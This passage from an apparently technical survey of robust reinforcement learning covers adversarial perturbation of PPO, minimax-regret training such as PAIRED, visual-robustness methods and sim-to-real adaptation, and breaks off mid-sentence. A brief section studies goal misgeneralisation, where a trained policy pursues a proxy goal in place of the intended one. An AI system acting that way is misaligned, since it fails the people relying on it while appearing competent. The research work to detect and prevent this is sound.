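PPO's performance on the running cheetah dropped quickly as Gu and colleagues added noise to its observations or actions, especially when the noise was present only during testing. In another experiment, a large language model received a description of the task and the current state and reward, then chose false observations for a four-legged robot. These false observations reduced PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range did. Average performance under random noise can therefore overestimate performance under deliberate attack.

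Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in algorithms designed for robustness. One, OMPO, did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they were constant. However, those tests applied the disturbances during both training and testing, so they measure how well the algorithms learn under disturbance rather than how well they handle a new one. The benchmark also doesn't compare the four objectives on the same tasks.

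### Is the worst case too cautious?

A worst-case objective does not depend on how likely each environment is. Suppose one floor in a million has friction 0.01 and the rest have friction distributed uniformly between 0.5 and 1.0. Adding the rare floor hardly changes the push that is best on average, from 0.693 to 0.690. The push that is best in the worst case falls to 0.020, which moves the block less than 3 cm on a floor with friction 0.75. EPOpt is less extreme, because averaging over the worst tenth can raise the weight of a rare floor at most tenfold.

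The worst-case objective also works only if the engineer leaves out impossible environments. If the set includes a floor to which the block is glued, every policy misses by 1 m there. Any push from 0 to 1 misses by at most 1 m in the other environments, so the objective rates all these pushes equally, including not pushing. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises earlier methods for assuming a well-chosen set and tries to train useful policies even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

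Minimax regret prevents environments that are hard for every policy from determining the choice of policy, but rare environments can still determine it. Every push does equally badly on the glued floor, so regret there is always zero and the other floors determine the push, which is again 0.667. On the rare slippery floor, a robot that knew the friction was 0.01 could hit the mark, so a normal push has enormous regret and the minimax-regret push is also 0.020.

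Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this objective into a training method. In unsupervised environment design, the engineer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the training environments. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three policies together:

1. An adversary builds an environment.
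2. The policy being trained (the protagonist) and a second policy (the antagonist) each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the protagonist and the antagonist both fail. If policies get more reward for solving a maze faster, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

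Dennis and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose that success always earns between 0.8 and 1, failure earns between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds in every solvable environment. That policy's regret is never above 0.2. Any policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it can't be the minimax-regret policy.

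In Labyrinth, a maze designed by hand, policies trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, those trained against a worst-case adversary in 10%, and those trained with domain randomisation in none. In Maze, also designed by hand, PAIRED succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two methods in none. Each result comes from only five training runs with ten attempts each, but the difference has a clear explanation. Domain randomisation places walls at random, which rarely produces a maze, and the worst-case adversary often made the goal unreachable.

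Minimax regret can also leave easy improvements unlearned. Suppose the robot sometimes works on carpet, which it can recognise and which always has friction 0.8, so a push of 0.8 would be exact. On the bare floors, where friction is hidden, the largest miss can't go below 0.33 m. Because the objective depends only on the largest regret, any carpet push between about 0.53 and 1.07 scores as well as the exact one. Worst-case return has the same weakness. An engineer can avoid it by using average return to choose between policies whose largest regret is the same.

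### Regret has to be estimated

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED uses the antagonist's return instead, so if both policies fail in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero. Later methods often store randomly generated levels and replay those with the highest estimated regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines two common estimates of regret.

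Maximum Monte Carlo estimates regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level minus the value its network predicts, averaged over the steps of an episode. If an agent has always scored 0 on a level where 1 is possible, and correctly predicts 0, the estimate is 0 but the true regret is 1. It can therefore seem that the agent has nothing to learn from the hardest solvable levels. Positive value loss averages only the moments when the agent does better than predicted, but Mead and colleagues point out that a difficult level is more likely to produce results worse than predicted.

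Their alternative estimates regret from missed opportunities within an episode. If the predicted value rises to 0.8 because the agent is close to the goal, and the agent then moves away and gets a return of 0, the estimated regret is high. This estimate improved every method they tried it with. However, an overoptimistic prediction can give an impossible level a high score, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. That rule also excludes solvable levels that the agent has not yet solved.

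Some researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. It measures how useful a level is for learning now and doesn't require an estimate of the best return, but it gives no worst-case guarantee.

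### Regret and proxy goals

Minimax regret may also reduce goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains skilful but pursues a proxy for the intended goal. In one of the maze games used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse has to reach cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses little average return, but its regret on the other levels can be close to 1, so a regret-maximising adversary would choose those levels often.

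Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this protection holds for any mixture of levels in the set. If the policy observes the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture. They also show that maximising worst-case return gives no such guarantee, because it can still permit goal misgeneralisation when some levels allow only a low return under any policy, as with the glued floor.

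The experiments compared domain randomisation with two methods that replay high-regret levels. PLR⊥ can only replay levels that the random generator has produced, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to them. Each replay method used either exact regret, which a graph algorithm calculated for these simple mazes, or an estimate based on the best return seen so far.

In the cheese game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of training levels had the cheese away from the corner. Domain randomisation needed about ten times that share. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. With no such levels in training, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

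With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the game with keys and chests. The levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal have ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance. The best return seen so far is therefore below the best achievable return, and the estimate understates regret on the levels most useful for training. No simple graph algorithm can calculate the best achievable return for a walking robot in a physics simulator, so regret-based training would have to rely on estimates there too.

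## Coping with changes in what the agent sees

A robot can fail in a new room even when its task and the physics are unchanged, because a change in lighting, wall colour, table texture or camera position makes the camera images look different. Unlike changes in hidden friction, these changes do not alter the correct action, so a single policy could in principle work in every room. The hard part is training a network to ignore visual differences that don't matter.

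### What to keep and what to ignore

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation with a model called the block MDP. It has hidden states s, actions a, transition probabilities p(s′∣s, a), a reward function and an emission function q(x∣s), which gives the probability of observation x in state s. The main assumption is that each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the observations from each state form a block that doesn't overlap with any other. Environments in a family of block MDPs differ only in their emission functions, so the context affects only what the agent sees.

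The ideal representation recovers the hidden state from the image and discards the rest. For a robot washing dishes, it keeps the position and dirtiness of each dish and ignores the wallpaper. It also has to keep anything that affects later rewards. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but the representation also needs their velocities because these determine what happens next.

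The assumption fails when something important isn't visible in the image. If a new camera angle puts the block behind the robot's arm, images of different block positions can look identical, and no representation can distinguish them. The policy then needs memory or another sensor.

### Altering the training images

Image augmentation makes random changes to images during training. It may shift them by a few pixels, blend in another picture, or apply a random convolution, a filter with random weights that changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes. The method relies on the change leaving the value of every action the same:

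Q(x, a) = Q(τ(x), a)

where τ(x) is the altered image. The engineer has to check that this is true. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, and recolouring it could make a red traffic light look green.

Augmentation can destabilise algorithms that learn Q, the expected return from taking an action. These algorithms train the network to match a target:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)

where x′ is the next image. The network's own predictions are part of the target (usually through a slowly updated copy), so errors can feed back into training. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identify two problems. If the algorithm alters the next image, the target changes at random. Suppose that r = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that different tints move the predicted value of the next image between 8 and 12. The target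 for the same recorded step then moves between 8.2 and 11.8. Training only on altered images also makes the task harder to learn, and the resulting errors affect predictions for normal images too.

Their remedy, SVEA (stabilised Q-value estimation under augmentation), works as follows:

1. Take a recorded step and calculate the target y from the unaltered next image.
2. Make an altered copy of the current image.
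3. Train the network to predict the same target from both versions of the current image, with the loss ½(Q(x, a) − y)² + ½(Q(τ(x), a) − y)².
4. Train the policy on unaltered images only. It shares its image encoder with the value network, so it still benefits from the augmentation.

Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a mark or push a cube to it. They trained the policies in one scene and tested them in 25 scenes with random colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

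| Method | Reach, training | Reach, test | Push, training | Push, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random shifts only | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| Random convolution of current and next images | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

Careless augmentation improved the reaching policy's test score but almost prevented the robot from learning to push. SVEA avoided this problem, though it still failed in about half the pushing tests.

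The augmentation also has to suit the expected change. For a simulated walker with new colours, SVEA scored 760 with random convolution and 749 with overlaid pictures. When the background was a video, it scored 612 with random convolution and 819 with overlaid pictures.

### Random rendering and a standard view

Engineers often randomise a simulator's visual settings along with its physics. Unlike augmentation, which can only edit a finished image, a simulator can move the camera or a light and render the scene again with correct shadows.

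Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, found that wide visual variation can prevent learning. In a car-racing game whose background could be any colour, the policy trained with randomisation failed to learn. Their alternative trains on one appearance and adds a penalty:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ · E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

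Here x̃ is a recoloured version of image x, f is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy learned to drive in the original scene and also drove well with other backgrounds. The test colours came from the same range as the recoloured training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy could cope with other kinds of visual change.

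Slaoui and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the return can differ between two appearances. If the change of appearance alters the policy's action probabilities by at most κ in total variation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference is at most

2κ/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000κ. The returns cannot differ by more than 200, so the bound is useful only when κ is below 0.01. It explains why the penalty might help but guarantees little about a trained network.

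James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, used random rendering to train an image translator instead of training the policy on it directly. Their method, RCAN (randomised-to-canonical adaptation networks), has four steps:

1. Render each simulated scene twice. One image has random textures and lighting. The other is a canonical view, with fixed lighting and plain colours for the background, the tray and each part of the arm.
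2. Train a network to turn the random image into the canonical one. It also predicts depth and labels each pixel as object, tray, divider, arm or background, which helps it learn the layout of the scene. A second network learns to distinguish real canonical images from translated ones, which pushes the translator to produce sharp images.
3. Train the grasping policy in simulation, giving it the translated image together with the original.
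4. On the real robot, pass each camera image through the same translator, which treats it as one more random variation.

The robots tried to grasp objects that had not appeared in training. Every method in the table succeeded in at least 98% of attempts in simulation.

| Training images | Success on real robots |
|---|---|
| Canonical simulation only | 21% |
| Mild randomisation | 37% |
| Medium randomisation | 35% |
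| Heavy randomisation | 33% |
| RCAN | 70% |

Heavy randomisation used the same visual variation as RCAN, so the difference between 33% and 70% comes from how the method used the variation. James and colleagues suggest that the translator handles the visual complexity and leaves the policy with a simpler problem. (The mild version was not strictly zero-shot, because its backgrounds included six images from the real camera's viewpoint.)

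Translation errors caused a new kind of failure. The translator sometimes produced marks that resembled a small object in the gripper. The policy then could not detect that the gripper was empty, so it rarely reopened the gripper to try again.

### Grouping images by their consequences

Augmentation, random rendering and translation all require the engineer to decide which visual details are irrelevant. Bisimulation offers a way to learn this from rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. Exact equality is rare, so researchers use a distance:

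d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [(1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))]

P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state, W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, using d as the distance between states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. If a robot is 1 m from its goal in both a red room and a blue room, d between the two states is zero as long as colour has no effect on what follows.

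Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this into a training method called deep bisimulation for control:

1. Take two recorded steps and encode their images as lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂.
2. Use a learned model to predict the distribution of the next encoding for each step.
3. Calculate a target distance: the difference between the two rewards plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions.
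4. Adjust the encoder so that the distance between z₁ and z₂ is closer to the target.

Earlier methods often trained an encoder to reconstruct the whole image, so it had to store details such as clouds and buildings. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues report that their method was substantially more robust when videos played in the background of simulated control tasks.

The method depends on informative rewards. If every recorded reward is zero, an encoder that gives all images the same code satisfies the objective perfectly, although the code is useless. The objective also applies only to images seen in training, so an image with an unfamiliar background could get an arbitrary code.

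Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, address the second problem by having the simulator show the same state under several visual settings. Their loss requires those views to have the same encoding, and the distance between two states to stay the same when they are shown under different settings. The method assumes that the agent knows the current setting, which would be hard for a robot to determine if its camera had been knocked out of place.

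Researchers still use bisimulation. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions so that the agent can plan. The model predicts an encoding of the next image rather than the image itself, and the loss is meant to suppress visual details that don't affect the task.

### Looking for rules that hold in every training domain

If researchers have several distinct training domains, they can look for features whose meaning is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and co-workers proposed in 2019 for supervised learning, looks for a representation φ and a predictor w that solve

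minimise Σ R_e(w, φ) subject to w being the best predictor for φ in every domain e

where R_e is the prediction error in domain e. A feature that predicts well in one domain and less well in another fails the condition, because the best way to use it differs between the two.

Suppose the block-pushing robot works on floors with friction 0.5 or 1.0, which are equally common. It can see each floor's texture and colour. Texture correctly indicates the friction on 80% of floors in every building. Colour is correct on 95% of floors in one training building and 85% in the other, but on only 10% in the test building. Errors in the two cues are independent. The table shows the root-mean-square miss for the best policy that uses each set of cues.

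| Cues used | Training buildings | Test building |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.27 m | 0.27 m |
| Colour | 0.22 m | 0.57 m |
| Both | 0.19 m | 0.46 m |

Ordinary training would use both cues because that gives the smallest training error. The invariance condition rules out colour. When the colour indicates a grippy floor, the best push is k = 0.91 in one training building and 0.79 in the other, so no single rule based on colour is best in both. Texture satisfies the condition because, when it indicates a grippy floor, the best push is 0.75 in both buildings.

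Now suppose colour is correct on 90% of floors in both training buildings. The best push for a floor that looks grippy is 0.85 in both, so colour meets the condition. Invariant training would use both cues and miss by 0.46 m in the test building, just like ordinary training. More data from those two buildings would not help. The same problem occurs in the CoinRun experiment described earlier, where the coin was at the end of every training level.

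A limited choice of actions can also hide the difference between domains. If the robot could choose only k = 0.5 or k = 1.0, the same colour rule would be best at both 95% and 85% accuracy. Colour would then meet the condition even though its reliability varies.

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) adapted the principle to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. They train one policy per domain, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. They update the policies in turn, adjusting each one to raise the average policy's return in its own domain. Under certain conditions, the average policy is invariant when no change to any one policy would raise this return.

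On a linear control problem with 1,000 irrelevant inputs that differed between domains, the method trained on two domains had a cost of 78.8 in a new domain, compared with 97.7 for ordinary training. With ten training domains, the costs were 43.2 and 68.8. Increasing the number of domains therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method. A controller that observed the true state had a cost of 32.1.

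The benefit was less clear in a game where the agent uses a key to open a door. After training with red and green keys, the invariant policy earned an average reward of 0.85 with grey keys, compared with 0.80 for PPO. PPO's average varied so much between its ten training runs that the difference could be due to chance, although the invariant policy was more consistent.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues instead trained an encoder to separate features shared by all domains from features specific to one. A classifier learns to identify the domain from the shared features, while the encoder learns to prevent this. On a simulated cheetah with new background colours, the model made better predictions after training on two backgrounds than on one. They found invariant risk minimisation itself very hard to tune.

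In *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021), a policy that used only an invariant variable had bounded worst-case regret in new environments, while the regret of a policy that also used a non-invariant variable had no upper limit. The researchers told the algorithm which variable was invariant, so the experiment shows that knowing this variable helps, but not how to find it.

### Pretrained encoders and the RL-ViGen results

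A policy can also use an image encoder already trained on photographs. PIE-G, a method from 2022, uses the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs with far more varied textures and lighting than one simulator provides.

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared PIE-G with seven other methods. Each policy was trained in one fixed scene, then tested in new scenes without further training. The table shows how much of its training score each method kept in two of the benchmark's task groups, driving and tabletop tasks with a robot arm. Wibowo and colleagues calculated these approximate percentages.

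| Method | Arm: new background | Arm: video background and moving light | Arm: different robot arm | Driving: hardest light and weather | Driving: new road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G (pretrained encoder) | 70% | 33% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| SGQN (focus on important pixels) | 62% | 34% | 25% | 13% | 18% |
| SRM (random removal of image frequencies) | 60% | 14% | 22% | 49% | 14% |
| SVEA | 60% | 18% | 24% | 24% | 4% |
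| DrQ-v2 (small random shifts) | 10% | 10% | 16% | 4% | 0% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that no method is best across all tasks and types of change. PIE-G kept the most performance when the background changed and did best at indoor navigation with new colours and lighting. It did less well at night driving. They attribute this to the ImageNet photographs, which mostly contain fine detail, whereas dark scenes have little. SRM replaces parts of the image's fine or coarse detail with noise during training, which may explain why it did better in the dark.

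DrQ-v2 had the highest training score on the arm tasks and nearly the lowest test scores, so training results were again a poor guide to generalisation.

A method can also do well for the wrong reason. DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2, scored highest on new road layouts, with 16 compared with 13 or less for the others. Its training score was only about 38, while most of the others scored about 90. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ had learned to act in much the same way whatever the image showed, so visual changes would have little effect on it.

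Camera changes were difficult for most methods. On the robot-hand tasks, PIE-G and SGQN had success rates of 71% and 73% after a small change. After a large change in position, angle and field of view, PIE-G fell far behind SGQN, as the earlier comparison showed. SRM and SVEA did even worse, at 13% and 10%. VRL3 and CURL, which have no special protection against visual change, did slightly better than PIE-G, SRM and SVEA. Training a policy to ignore colour and texture may not help it judge positions from a new viewpoint.

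These methods all date from before 2025. Robot foundation models now use much more pretraining, but in the LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests described earlier, π0.5 still usually failed when the camera moved, even after training with similar changes on other tasks. Even with large-scale pretraining, robots therefore still need to be trained and tested with the camera positions they may have.

### Does visual robustness help when the physics changes?

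There is little reason to expect a policy that is robust to visual changes to also be robust to changes in dynamics. The block MDP assumes the transitions are the same in every environment, so its guarantees do not cover a change in friction. A policy that ignores the colour of the floor will still push a block too hard if the floor is more slippery than any in training.

Making a policy robust to visual changes can even make it worse at handling physical ones. Suppose shiny floors are slippery, and the shine reveals the friction exactly. A robot that uses this cue can hit the 1 m mark every time. If augmentation randomly adds and removes shine, the robot learns to ignore it and has to use the same compromise push on every floor, so it misses by 0.20 m (root mean square) even on the training floors. A bisimulation-based encoder should keep the cue, because shiny and dull floors lead to different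 rewards.

The RL-ViGen results suggest that the benefits of methods designed for visual robustness do not transfer well from a new background to a new robot arm. With a new background, the four such methods tested kept 60% to 70% of their training scores on the arm tasks, while DrQ-v2 kept 10%. With a different arm, the four methods kept 22% to 25% and DrQ-v2 kept 16%, so most of their advantage disappeared. The new arm changed both the image and the movement produced by each command, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the lower scores.

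Wibowo and colleagues count moving lights and video backgrounds as changes in dynamics, so a reader could mistake PIE-G's good results under those conditions for evidence that it copes with changes in friction, mass or motor strength.

Sonar and colleagues tested a purely physical change. They trained a simulated robot to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, then raised the friction to as much as 1.5. At that level, the invariant policy opened 81% of the doors and PPO opened 78%, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. However, the invariant policy learned to hook the handle securely in all five runs, whereas PPO usually pushed with the outside of the hook, which worked less well on stiff doors. This suggests that invariance across physical domains can lead to a sturdier technique. It is not evidence that visual training helps policies cope with physical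 changes, because the training domains differed in friction. To test that, researchers would need to compare policies with different levels of visual robustness when only the friction changes.

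## Using data from the real system

If a policy trained only in simulation makes too many errors, engineers can record data from the real robot and use it to correct the simulator, the policy or the robot's motor controllers. Even a few seconds of recordings can help a lot. But engineers are then testing on a system they have already collected data from, so this is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

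### What the data changes and how to report it

Suppose the block-pushing robot will work on a floor with friction 0.55, and an engineer measures the friction to within 0.05 before training. The training range then shrinks from 0.5–1.0 to 0.5–0.6, and the best single push falls from k = 0.693 to k = 0.547.

| Test friction | Trained without measurements | Trained after measuring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the measured floor) | 0.26 m too far | Less than 0.01 m short |
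| 0.75 | 0.08 m short | 0.27 m short |
| 1.0 | 0.31 m short | 0.45 m short |

The measurement removes nearly all the error on the measured floor but makes the robot perform worse on the other two. A good result on the measured floor is therefore poor evidence of how well the robot will perform on any other floor.

Papers use "zero-shot" more loosely than this. *HyperSim* (2026), on robot manipulation, calls training on simulated data alone zero-shot and adding a little real data few-shot. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) calls its transfer zero-shot because the policy never trains on the real robot, although it sets the simulator's parameter ranges from recordings of that robot. Under the stricter definition this is adaptation, because the policy gets information about the test system through those ranges.

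It also matters which machine supplied the data. If an engineer collects data from one robot and tests the policy on another of the same model, the result on the second robot is still evidence of domain generalisation. Researchers should therefore report which machine the data came from, how much there was and what the developers used it for.

The options below run roughly from the least real data to the most.

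| Option | Example of the real data | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring parameters | One swing test of a motor | Individual simulator settings |
| Fitting a distribution | 13 seconds of an arm pushing a box | The randomisation ranges |
| Correcting the dynamics | Recordings of a humanoid attempting its task | The simulator's response to commands |
| Co-training | 10 to 150 demonstrations | The policy |
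| Fine-tuning on hardware | Repeated attempts at the task | The policy |

### Measuring parameters

Some parameters need only a scale or a stopwatch. For the rest, engineers use system identification, which searches for the settings that make the simulator reproduce recorded movements. If the simulator f predicts the next state from state s, action a and settings ξ, the usual aim is to

minimise Σ ‖f(s, a; ξ) − s′‖²

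over the recorded steps, where s′ is the next state of the real robot.

The recordings have to contain movements that depend on the setting being estimated. For example, nobody can infer the friction of a box that never moves. In a simulated test by Tiboni and colleagues, the recordings mostly showed a box moving forwards, and the estimated sideways friction was 0.60 when the true average was 0.80.

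Minimising squared error also gives a single value for each setting, even if the search starts with a distribution. The average error across simulators can't be lower than the error of the best-fitting one, so putting all the probability on that simulator minimises the average. The policy then trains without any allowance for errors in the estimate.

### Fitting a distribution with DROPO

DROPO instead looks for a distribution of settings that makes the recorded movements likely. It works with recordings from any safe policy, or from a person guiding the arm by hand:

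1. Start with a guess at the mean and standard deviation of each setting.
2. Draw many simulators from this distribution. For each recorded step, put every simulator in the recorded state and apply the recorded action.
3. Calculate the mean s̄ and covariance Σ of the resulting next states, adding a small constant ε to each variance to represent sensor noise.
4. Score the real next state s′ by its log-likelihood, −½[log det Σ + (s′ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s′ − s̄)], and add up the scores.
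5. Adjust the means and standard deviations to raise the total, and repeat from step 2.
6. Train the policy with ordinary randomisation over the final distribution.

The constant ε determines how much of the unexplained variation counts as noise. If it is too small, the fitted ranges become too wide, because they also account for sensor noise. If it is too large, the method reduces to system identification. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the simulator's average prediction error stops falling noticeably.

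They tested the method on data from a simulated hopping robot, first with a correct model and then with one whose torso mass was held 1 kg too low during fitting. The table gives the means and, for the second fit, the standard deviations.

| Part | True mass | Fit with correct torso | Fit with wrong torso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh | 3.93 kg | 3.93 kg | 4.71 ± 0.67 kg |
| Lower leg | 2.71 kg | 2.71 kg | 3.18 ± 0.21 kg |
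| Foot | 5.09 kg | 5.09 kg | 4.39 ± 0.83 kg |

With the correct torso, the standard deviations fell to about 0.00001 kg, the lowest value the search allowed. With the wrong torso, no single set of masses could reproduce the data, so the distribution stayed wide and its means moved away from the true masses. Policies trained on this distribution still did almost as well as those trained in the correct simulator.

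On a real robot arm that pushed a box with an off-centre weight, policies trained with DROPO stopped the box as close as 2 cm from the target and consistently beat the alternatives. The fitted distribution was so narrow that its width can hardly explain this result. The fitted mass was 1.065 kg with a standard deviation of only 0.00013 kg, and the other settings were almost as narrow. The advantage over a squared-error method probably came from different mean values. One coordinate of the centre of mass ended at the limit of its search range, which suggests that the fit was compensating for something else.

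When a different robot arm hit a hockey puck towards a target, DROPO and the squared-error method did about equally well, and both beat uniform ranges. That experiment fitted 18 parameters, and Tiboni and colleagues warn that the search could require too much computation with many more.

### Why the fitted distribution shrinks

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, by Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, analyses what this kind of fitting does as the data grow. Let ξ* be the settings of the real system, and let the fitted distribution be Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, written together as φ = (m, Σ). For N recorded transitions, the method maximises

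L_N(φ) = (1/N) Σ log q_φ(s′∣s, a), where q_φ(s′∣s, a) = E[p_ξ(s′∣s, a)] with ξ drawn from φ

Here p_ξ is the next-state density in the simulator with settings ξ, so q_φ is the average prediction of the randomised simulators. The main theorems assume that ξ* belongs to the simulator family and that the transitions are independent draws. They also use five numbered assumptions:

1. **Regularity.** Every simulator's next-state density exists, stays below a constant K and varies continuously with ξ.
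2. **Compactness.** The search covers a closed and bounded set of means and covariances.
3. **Positivity.** Every recorded transition has a density of at least c > 0 under every candidate φ.
4. **Identifiability.** If q_φ matches the real transition probabilities at almost all states and actions covered by the data, then φ = (ξ*, 0).
5. **Uniform Lipschitz continuity.** For every transition, log q_φ changes by at most a constant times the change in φ.

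Assumptions 1 to 4 give weak consistency. For any tolerance ε > 0, the probability that the best fit φ̂_N is more than ε away from (ξ*, 0) goes to zero as N grows. Assumption 5 gives strong consistency, so φ̂_N converges to (ξ*, 0) with probability 1.

The proof of weak consistency has three steps:

1. With unlimited data, the objective equals a constant minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real transitions and q_φ. This divergence is zero only when the two match, so identifiability makes (ξ*, 0) the only maximum.
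2. Because the search set is compact, every φ outside a given distance of (ξ*, 0) scores at least some η > 0 below the maximum.
3. As N grows, L_N approaches its unlimited-data value for all φ at once. When the largest error is below η/3, no distant φ can have the highest score.

The proof of strong consistency covers the search set with finitely many small balls. The chance of a large error at each centre falls exponentially with N, and assumption 5 extends this result to the rest of each ball. An engineer can't use the theorems to work out how much data is enough, because η is unknown in practice.

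The zero in (ξ*, 0) is the covariance, so under the identifiability condition the fitted distribution shrinks to the true parameters, and with enough data the method becomes system identification. This happened with the hopping robot with the correct torso. Fitting also improves the earlier bound C/ν + Lε, where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. With enough data, ν exceeds 0.5 for any chosen distance from ξ*, compared with 0.20 for the block's uniform range.

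Some of the assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Gaussian noise violates positivity because its density can be arbitrarily close to zero, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that weak consistency also holds under a milder condition on rare transitions. Regularity excludes deterministic simulators with continuous states because their next states have no density, but DROPO's constant ε adds the noise needed to give them one.

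When the data cover too few situations, the distribution may not be identifiable. The fit then approaches a set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well. For example, friction and gravity affect how far a block slides only through their product, so sliding distances can't be used to estimate them separately. The product is enough for pushing the block, but a robot that has to lift it needs to know gravity itself.

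### When no simulator matches the robot

If the real system is outside the simulator family, there is no ξ* to find. The fit then approaches whatever distribution gives the recorded transitions the highest likelihood. Fickinger and colleagues bound the cost for an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1:

real value gap ≤ value gap in the fitted model + 4H²Δ

where Δ is the largest total-variation distance between the real next-state distribution and q_φ. Their proof actually gives 2H²Δ. Even so, with 1,000 steps the bound is informative only when Δ is below 0.0005. It also concerns a model that in effect redraws its settings at every step, whereas ordinary randomisation keeps them fixed for an episode.

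Such a fit can mislead when friction rises with speed, as it does for the block on the floor. Pushes at 2 and 4 m/s match constant friction coefficients of 0.63 and 0.75. Fitting constant friction to equal numbers of pushes at each speed would give a mean of about 0.69 and a standard deviation of about 0.06, and more pushes at those speeds would not narrow the distribution. The resulting policy stops the block 7 cm short of the 1 m mark, while the robot trained on the range 0.5 to 1.0, with no real data, stopped it 6 cm short.

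Recording pushes at 3.8 m/s, the speed needed to reach the mark, would have given a coefficient of 0.74 and an accurate push, so a wrong model can still be useful if the recordings resemble the task. But with a target 0.3 m away, a push calculated with the same coefficient would send the block 5 cm too far.

### Learning a correction from real movements

Engineers can also keep the simulator's parameters and learn a correction to its behaviour. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, do this for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot:

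1. Train a policy in simulation to copy human movements, such as jumps.
2. Run it on the real robot and record the states and actions with onboard sensors and motion capture.
3. Place the simulated robot in each recorded state. Train a second policy, the delta action model, to change the recorded action so that the next simulated state matches the real one. A penalty discourages large changes.
4. Freeze this model, build it into the simulator and continue training the first policy there.
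5. Run the first policy on the real robot without the delta action model.

The corrected simulator is

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t))

where Δ is the learned change. If the real motors are too weak for a jump, Δ learns to weaken the leg commands in simulation, and the policy has to find a movement that works with weak legs. Like the random torques used to train the humanoid TOCABI, Δ can vary with posture and speed.

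Gao and colleagues report lower tracking errors than with system identification, domain randomisation or a learned correction to the next state. The robot jumped 1.5 m forwards and 1.3 m sideways. Their correction to the commands can reproduce only errors that some change of command would cause, so it suits weak motors better than a slipping foot. It also learns from movements made by the first version of the policy, so it may be wrong once further training changes those movements.

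### Making the motors match the simulator

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, change the robot instead. Their simulated joints behave like an ideal spring and damper that pulls each joint towards the commanded angle. On the real robot, a controller at each joint makes the motor behave the same way, correcting it 500 times a second. It has three parts:

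- A feedforward part calculates the torque that would make an idealised model of the motor follow the simulated response.
- A feedback part corrects any difference between the real joint angle and that response.
- A disturbance observer compares the commanded torque with the measured motion, attributes the difference to friction or load, and cancels it.

Without the observer, the joint's response is

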